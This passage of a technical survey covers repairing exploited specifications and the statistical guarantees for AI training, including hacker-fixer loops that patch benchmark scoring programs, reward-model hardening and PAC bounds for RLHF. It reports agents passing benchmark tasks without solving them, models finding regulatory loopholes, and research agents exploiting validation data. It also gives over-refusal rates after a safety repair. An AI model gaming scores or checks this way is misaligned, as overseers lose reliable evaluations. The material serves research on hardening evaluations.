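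| System | Attacker | Evidence that an attack worked | What the repair changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Language model with fixed lists, adjusting how often it uses each item | Language-model judge and prepared pairs of answers | Reward model and policy | Success rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% |
| Benchmark patching | Coding agent that can inspect the benchmark | High score without doing the task | Scoring program | Two benchmarks at 0% and two below 10%, after selection |
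| Simulated regulations | Model trained further after every patch | Outcome in a simulator, within the rules so far | Written rules, with the scoring unchanged | Loopholes accumulated for 100 rounds |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because ARES reports a success rate, while Liu and colleagues report a running total, which cannot fall. At a success rate of 4.3%, a thousand more attempts against the repaired ARES system would still expose about 43 failures. The simulated patches also had some effect. Most of the simulations reached their highest score early, and in four of the five, no strategy in the final round passed the check against the accumulated rules.

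The attacker in ARES changes only how it combines items from its lists, whereas the attacker in the simulations is a model that learns from every patch. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this learning on 32 simulations of real regulations. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real institutions later closed. The same model without training, given the same growing list of patches, found 43%.

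The effect of a repair probably also depends on what it changes. ARES corrects the reward, so harmful answers are no longer rewarded. In the simulations, the score still rewards the exploit and the rules only prohibit certain ways of getting that reward, so the model still has an incentive to look for others. Larger penalties for bad outcomes did not remove this incentive. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 20, the model found its first loophole later but still rediscovered most of the historical ones. No experiment has varied the attacker, the evaluator and the repaired object separately across these systems, so their individual effects remain uncertain.

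### Testing patches on unseen attacks

The most direct test for overfitting is to keep some attacks out of the patching loop. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, did this with two benchmarks. In their loop of language models, a hacker tries to pass a task without solving it, a fixer edits the scoring program to block the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the program still accepts real solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. In the final tests, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro either followed exploits that others had published or looked for its own.

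| Share that passed the scoring program | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the patches generalized to every attack in the test. On Terminal Bench, a varied collection of command-line tasks, they generalized only partly. The same models attacked and repaired both benchmarks, so the difference probably comes from the scoring programs. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same scoring program, and a shared store lets a fix found on one task protect the others. The researchers tested the final program for one task, and all its fixes came from 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks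 have more varied tests, so a fix for one task often doesn't protect another.

RRI tries to do something similar for rubrics by turning exploits into general advice, which it keeps in a short memo for the model that writes the rubrics. After 17 versions, the memo's advice was to avoid criteria that an answer can meet just by naming a topic, and to require specific claims that a judge can check. Such advice can prevent a whole class of exploits, unlike a criterion about one type of dislocation, which protects only one rubric.

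### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures covers only the behaviour it tried, unlike a verifier's proof, which covers every possible input. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' loop, the hacker could not read the scoring program and tasks did not share fixes. On the KernelBench task, this version stopped in the second round because the hacker had failed three times in a row. Yet 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks based on published exploits still worked afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7, which was given no hints, succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before any patching.

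When the hacker could read the scoring program and tasks shared fixes, it was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after 14 rounds, even though every attack in the separate tests had failed since the eighth round. A search can therefore keep finding failures after a specification has become much harder to exploit, or stop finding them while it is still easy to exploit. Adv-RM's attacks stopped working after two rounds, but they did not target errors that both reward models share, so such errors may remain.

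Finding no failures in randomly chosen cases would put a statistical limit on the failure rate for similar cases, but a directed search doesn't provide that limit because it doesn't choose cases at random. A policy in training may also try different answers from the attacker's, and far more of them.

Some failures can't be found or patched using only the available evidence. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so changing the scoring program won't help it tell the two apart unless the benchmark's designers also give it access to other information.

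### The cost of over-correction

Searching for wrongly accepted behaviour can show that a specification is too weak, which successful demonstrations can never do, but it can never show that a specification is too strong. If the form for airport codes rejected every code, an attacker would find no failures, even though the form would also reject every valid code. When a specification is updated only on successful attacks, nothing stops it from rejecting good behaviour as well.

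On KernelBench, the final patched scoring program stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from both test models. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues had checked the patches against a reference solution instead of using a language model as the solver. The reference did not load custom code in the standard way, so nobody noticed when the patches blocked that method. The figures in the table come from a later version, in which a language model saw the rejected solutions and relaxed two of the defences.

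Over-correction can also hide flaws that the patches have not fixed. After the fifth round, the KernelBench patches stopped every attack that Gemini 3.1 Pro made without hints. When the researchers relaxed the same two defences in that version, 61% of these attacks succeeded, so most of the apparent protection had come from blocking things that honest solutions need. An attack success rate therefore means little without the acceptance rate for honest solutions.

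A solver reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Terminal Bench loop used a language model as the solver, but the share of honest solutions that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, where the agent must debug a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compares the agent's calculations with a reference. The test blocked agents that had only pretended to fix the model, but it also rejected legitimate solutions that had changed the formula being optimized.

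For a language model, the equivalent side effect is refusing harmless requests. Liang and colleagues included examples of such refusals in their repair data, and the repaired model refused 10% of harmless test requests, up from 7% before the repair. Without those examples, it refused 19%, while its share of safe responses on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, rose only from 97% to 99%. Liang and colleagues expect a similar trade-off for the failures that remain after their second round. Many of these involve requests where it is unclear whether a helpful answer would do harm, so patching them requires someone to decide what property is intended.

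## What generalization guarantees exist

A random sample of cases supports a guarantee about unseen cases, while a directed search for failures does not. In learning theory, this guarantee is usually probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with high probability over the draw of examples, the learned specification is wrong on only a small share of new cases from the same source.

### A bound for a finite hypothesis class

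Suppose a learner has a finite hypothesis class H and receives n labelled examples drawn independently from the same distribution. It returns any hypothesis in H that agrees with all of them. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the label of a new example from that distribution.

The learner fails only if a hypothesis with an error above ε fits every example by luck. Such a hypothesis fits one example with probability below 1 − ε, and all n with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

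$$n \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most ε.

For instance, there are $2^{30}$ ways to choose a rubric's criteria from a list of 30 candidates. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 2,380 examples are enough, and doubling the number of possible rubrics adds only 69. For the form that accepts or rejects codes by length, the bound is 577 examples with all sixteen rules and 461 with the five threshold rules. A teacher who knows the right threshold needs only two examples, but random examples may repeat the same lengths. The no-free-lunch theorem for CEGIS does not contradict the bound, because here the learner may be wrong on 1% of cases, which could be the ones that matter most.

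The learner has to fix the class before seeing the examples. The contrived class of cubics modulo 19 breaks this condition. The class also has to be small. By this formula, a reward model with 4,096 32-bit weights would need about 9 million examples. Neural networks often generalize from far fewer, but this argument cannot explain why.

A preference for short hypotheses can replace the limit on the size of the hypothesis class. Each hypothesis with a b-bit description gets a share $2^{-b}$ of the permitted failure probability δ. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ, and b ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the bound. A 30-bit hypothesis then needs the same 2,380 examples, even if the class is infinite.

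The bound applies even if the intended property is not in the class. For example, if the threshold rule "three or more" is consistent with the examples for the airport form, the bound implies that four-letter codes are probably rare in the distribution.

Labels are a more serious limitation, because the error counts disagreement with the labels and not with the intended property. A reward model that reproduces people's preference for long answers has no error in this sense. People also answer inconsistently, so usually no hypothesis fits every comparison. The guarantee is then weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every hypothesis exceeds its error on the examples by at most

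$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the same $2^{30}$ rubrics, a margin of 0.01 now takes about 119,000 examples. Even then, the error on the examples may be large. Bastani (2021) points out in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* that learning theory can show that a model is nearly as good as the best one in its class, but not that the best one performs well.

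In practice, the first assumption to fail is usually that the specification will be applied to the same distribution as in training. This assumption failed for the feeding robot once reinforcement learning began.

### How optimization weakens the bound

A limit on how far behaviour shifts can rescue part of the guarantee. Let p(y) be the probability of behaviour y in training and q(y) its probability in use. If no behaviour is more than C times as likely in use as in training, then

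$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} q(y) \;\le\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} C\,p(y) \;=\; C\varepsilon.$$

For best-of-n sampling, C is at most n, because the sampler can return only a response it has drawn, and a response y with probability p(y) appears n·p(y) times on average in n draws. If a reward model badly misjudges 1% of responses, best-of-10 sampling returns a misjudged response at most 10% of the time. At n = 100 the bound is 100%, which no longer guarantees anything.

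This is a worst case, in which every misjudged response scores above all the others. The outcome depends heavily on the direction of the errors:

| How the reward model scores the misjudged 1% | Share of misjudged responses with best-of-100 |
|---|---|
| Above every other response | 63% |
| No differently from other responses | 1% |
| Below every other response | Almost 0% |

The first figure is 63% rather than 100% because 37% of batches contain no misjudged response. Real reward models fall somewhere between these cases, and theory does not predict where, so Gao and colleagues had to measure the point at which the reference score starts to fall. For their largest batches, of 60,000 responses, the bound would guarantee 1% error only if the reward model misjudged fewer than one response in six million.

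Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like the n in best-of-n sampling, and the usual KL penalty restricts only an average over responses. Best-of-19 sampling has a KL divergence of about 2 from the starting model and makes no response more than 19 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence can give a 10% probability to a response that the starting model would produce about once in 12 billion attempts. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one can grow exponentially with the divergence. The summarization models they trained ended with divergences of 27 to 69. At 27, a typical response is about 500 billion times as likely as under the starting model.

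### Examples that depend on earlier results

The bound also requires independently drawn examples, and counterexamples are not drawn independently. The verifier returns each one because the current candidate fails on it, so a candidate that fits all the counterexamples so far may still fail on most inputs. Actively chosen questions have the same drawback. Both kinds of example still have some use, but the formula for n gives a meaningless result if they are counted.

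A held-out set gives a weaker guarantee when developers use its results to decide what to try next. In an extreme example, a developer tests 101 rules that answer at random on 100 held-out yes-or-no questions. The developer learns only whether each rule got more than half of the questions right, and flips every answer of the rules that did not. Each answer from the resulting rules has a 54% chance of matching the held-out label. A majority vote among the 101 rules then scores about 79% on the held-out questions, although it is right only half the time on new ones. Choosing the best random rule would score about 62% on the held-out questions. The vote scores 17 points higher because it combines what the developer learned from all 101 tests on the same data.

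AI systems that revise themselves can overfit to the examples they use to choose their revisions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a stress test in which a question-answering system repeatedly changed how it selected evidence or used its memory. The system proposed each change using 20 fixed examples and kept the change if its score on the same 20 improved. The average gain on those examples reached 24.44 points and diverged from the gain on 100 separate test examples.

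*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem. One remedy is differential privacy, which requires that replacing any single example barely change the probability of any result the analyst sees. This usually means adding random noise to the scores. The analyst then cannot tailor a hypothesis to particular examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) develops max-information, a measure of how much information results reveal about the data, which also covers a sequence of analyses in which each depends on earlier results.

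A simpler approach is to limit the feedback and count its possible values. If a developer's next step depends only on the feedback so far, then the number of possible final candidates is at most the number of possible feedback histories, F. F can therefore replace |H| in the bound. *VERSE* (2026), which uses this argument for systems that revise AI agents, gives the cost of several kinds of feedback. With m held-out tasks, each round adds at most ln 2 to ln F if the developer learns only whether the score improved. It adds at most ln(m + 1) for the score itself, and up to m ln 3 for a list of the tasks whose outcome changed. Putting these costs into the second formula above, for 20 rounds with 1,000 held-out tasks, gives the following limits at 95% confidence:

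| Feedback in each round | ln F after 20 rounds | Largest overestimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 points |
| Improved or not | 14 | 9.2 points |
| Exact score | 138 | 26.6 points |
| Tasks whose outcome changed | Up to 21,972 | No limit |

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same idea to test each proposed revision, dividing the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) counts fewer histories because a rejected revision leaves the agent unchanged. A fifth acceptance can be reached in about 75 million ways within 100 proposals, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible sequences of acceptances and rejections.

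Such limits are often pessimistic. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites several studies in which researchers reused benchmarks with less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. This may be because most revisions come from general knowledge rather than from the held-out results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure overfitting by how long a description an expert would need to reproduce a model. The expert knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. A short description can contain little information about the quirks of the test data.

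The worst case becomes more realistic when an agent pursues the score aggressively. In the same study's stress tests, AI research agents could see individual validation examples and were told to maximize the validation score. They found strategies that worked only with access to those examples.

### Testing a finished specification

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to stop revising the specification and test it on a fresh sample. With only one candidate left, ln|H| is zero and the bound requires far fewer examples. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (Chen, Lii and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the argument with a large shipment of goods. If more than a share ε of the items are defective, n random items are all good with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For ε = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5%. A specification that passes 300 fresh random tests therefore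 has a failure rate of at most about 1%, at 95% confidence.

If the specification fails one of the tests and someone repairs it, the 300 cases are no longer fresh. A new sample solves this, but repeated attempts also give a bad candidate more chances to pass by luck. Dana Angluin's solution, which Chen and colleagues use, divides the permitted failure probability δ among the attempts, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. The i-th candidate then has to pass

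$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

new tests. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 369 for the first candidate, 993 for the tenth and 7,232 for the hundredth. A developer who commits in advance to at most 100 attempts can divide δ equally and use 761 tests each time.

The result applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that branches when two 64-bit integers are both zero. Users may enter two zeros every day, but a random test input reaches that branch with probability $2^{-128}$, so even a million random tests would almost certainly miss an error there.

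### Programs with probabilistic guarantees

Chen and colleagues use this kind of sampling to verify programs that are too complex for an exact proof. They describe each run by the sequence of branches it takes. A learner builds a finite automaton to represent the sequences that can occur, using a solver to check whether particular sequences are possible. It then searches the automaton for a sequence that leads to an error. If the solver finds that this sequence can occur, the program has a bug. If the sequence cannot occur, the learner uses it as a counterexample to correct the automaton.

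Once the automaton contains no error, random tests check whether it omits any real behaviour. To reach rare branches, the researchers use a testing tool that reverses one decision at a time and solves for an input that follows the new path. They restart the tool for each batch of paths so that the batches are independent. If every path in enough batches fits the automaton, they can conclude, with the chosen confidence, that the probability of another batch from the same tool exposing an error is below ε.

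This guarantee covers inputs of zero much better than random testing does, but it now applies to the distribution of inputs that the testing tool generates. The first assumption to fail is that this distribution resembles actual use. A small probability of finding an error in a batch does not give the failure rate for users, who may mostly follow a path that the tool rarely explores.

Bastani applies PAC guarantees to programs that contain neural networks, such as one that decides whether an image shows a person. No theorem can promise that a network recognizes people well. However, a program that reports a person in every image never misses one, so some threshold always satisfies the requirement to miss few people. The algorithm looks for the strictest threshold that it can still certify. It counts the labelled images of people that each threshold misses, and allows k misses out of n, where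 k is the largest number satisfying

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \le \delta.$$

For the program to detect 95% of people with 95% confidence, its threshold may miss at most one of 100 images. With fewer than 59 images, even missing none is not enough evidence, so the program has to report a person every time. The guarantee therefore holds however few images there are, but the program may raise many false alarms.

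Bastani distinguishes between being right on 95% of all images, where every image without a person counts as a success, and being right on 95% of the images that contain a person. If only 3% of images contain people, a program that never reports anyone meets the first requirement but not the second.

A larger program has to divide the permitted error among its parts. To count people in a list of up to ten images with the same overall guarantee, the algorithm allows each detection a tenth of the error and a tenth of the failure probability. This raises the minimum number of labelled images of people from 59 to about 1,060. Bastani's synthesizer can also return "unknown" in uncertain cases, which makes wrong answers rare but means it does not always give a useful one. In practice, the first assumption to fail is again that the labelled images come from the same distribution as the images the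 program is used on. For example, the certificate no longer applies if a hospital replaces its scanner, even if the program has not changed.

### Preference learning and pessimism

The theory of preference learning directly addresses what happens after optimization. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under these assumptions, the error in weights fitted to $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, but only for the feature differences that the comparisons contain.

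A policy can still perform badly if it picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison, against a response that is better by one point. There is a 27% chance that the person prefers the poor one. If they do, the best fit gives it the highest reward the model allows, and the policy chooses it. Thousands of comparisons between other responses would not correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in one problem with only four possible responses, this kind of policy has an average loss of at least 0.1 for every n > 1.

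Their remedy is pessimism. The learner keeps the set Θ of all weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and chooses the policy whose worst reward within that set is highest:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot(\phi(s,\pi(s)) - v)\big].$$

Here φ(s, π(s)) contains the features of the policy's response to prompt s. A response unlike those in the data has a wide range of possible rewards, so its worst reward is low. In the four-response problem, the loss now shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The same caution kept the robot away from lava in inverse reward design, and here it requires a reference point v for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data.

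If the comparisons cover the features of a good policy, a pessimistic learner will do nearly as well as that policy, even without data about every response. This guarantee assumes that the features are known and fixed, which is the first assumption to fail. Developers of language models usually train the features along with the reward, so they cannot compute Θ this way. Zhu and colleagues regard penalties for moving away from the starting model as a practical substitute, but their theorem does not cover them. The guarantee can also be very loose when rewards differ widely, because people then choose the better response almost every time, and their choices give little information about how much better it is.

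*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) extends pessimism to reward models that are not weighted sums. Its algorithm chooses a policy by evaluating each candidate against the reward model that best combines a good fit to the comparisons with a low score for that candidate. With N comparisons, the chosen policy's loss relative to any policy the data cover well shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, multiplied by a factor that grows with the square of the coverage coefficient. This coefficient compares the reward model's possible error on the well-covered policy's responses with its error on the training comparisons.

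Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to adding a term that makes the policy imitate good responses. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison that favors the first over the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, minimizes its loss once the second response has zero probability. The policy may then give half the probability to the third response, which was not in the comparison. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the first response.

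The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class of possible reward models. This is its weakest assumption in practice, because a missing input is enough to break it. Without information about food, the feeding robot's reward model could not express the true reward, however pessimistic the learner was.

### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning on a reward model and prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy may make any response more than C times as likely as the starting model does. DPO's loss is then at most proportional to C times the square root of the average squared reward error. Global coverage cannot hold with a useful C for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The starting model gives at least one of them a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less,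 and a policy could always choose that one, so C is at least $10^{470}$.

If the starting model gives a response zero probability, a policy trained with DPO can fit the rewards accurately on the data and still produce that response. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is then infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the current policy and penalizes the divergence in those samples. If learned rewards stay between −R and R and the penalty has weight β, the divergence is at most 2R/β. It is then enough to have partial coverage, which limits C for policies within that distance.

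Partial coverage always holds for some finite C, but C may be enormous. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 100. The first assumption to fail is therefore that C is small enough for the bound to be informative. The comparison still helps explain why reinforcement learning often works better than DPO. When Song and colleagues added a penalty on newly sampled responses to DPO, the divergence of their smaller summarization model fell from 45 to 27. GPT-4 also chose its summaries in 46% of cases, up from 42%.

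With good coverage, a KL penalty can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove that the number of samples grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when the permitted loss ε is small. Halving the loss then takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many. However, the loss is measured in the reward minus the KL penalty, so a small loss does not mean that the policy earns nearly the highest possible reward. The result assumes that the true reward is in the class, and that a reward with a small average error on the starting model's responses cannot have a large error on any individual response. The second assumption is more likely to fail, because a shortcut may affect only a few unusual responses.

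### Stability from one set of prompts to another

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) studies overfitting to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. It uses algorithmic stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the resulting policy. If each prompt has little effect, the policy cannot depend heavily on quirks of the particular prompts chosen. The paper proves an upper bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best one that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. This rate does not get worse as the number of features grows.

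The proof assumes the true rewards are known, so it does not cover errors in a reward model learned from preferences. A policy trained on a flawed reward model could generalize perfectly to new prompts and still exploit the same flaw on all of them.

Two further assumptions are that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the prompts cover those features well. Coverage means that combinations of feature patterns from training can reproduce the features of any new prompt and response, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Li and colleagues call this weaker than requiring the data to span every possible direction, but rare kinds of request may still violate it. For the feeding robot, more attempts from in front of the face would never shrink the remainder for positions behind the head. For language models, the linear reward assumption probably fails even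 before the coverage assumption does, and Li and colleagues warn that ignoring this could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

Computation is another obstacle. The analysis uses about n² training steps on the full set of prompts, or n⁴ steps on one random prompt at a time, to reach the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps with the first method or a trillion with the second, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rates only in small simulations, with 24 and 32 features, that satisfied the assumptions. They add that a stable algorithm also faithfully reproduces any social biases in its training data.
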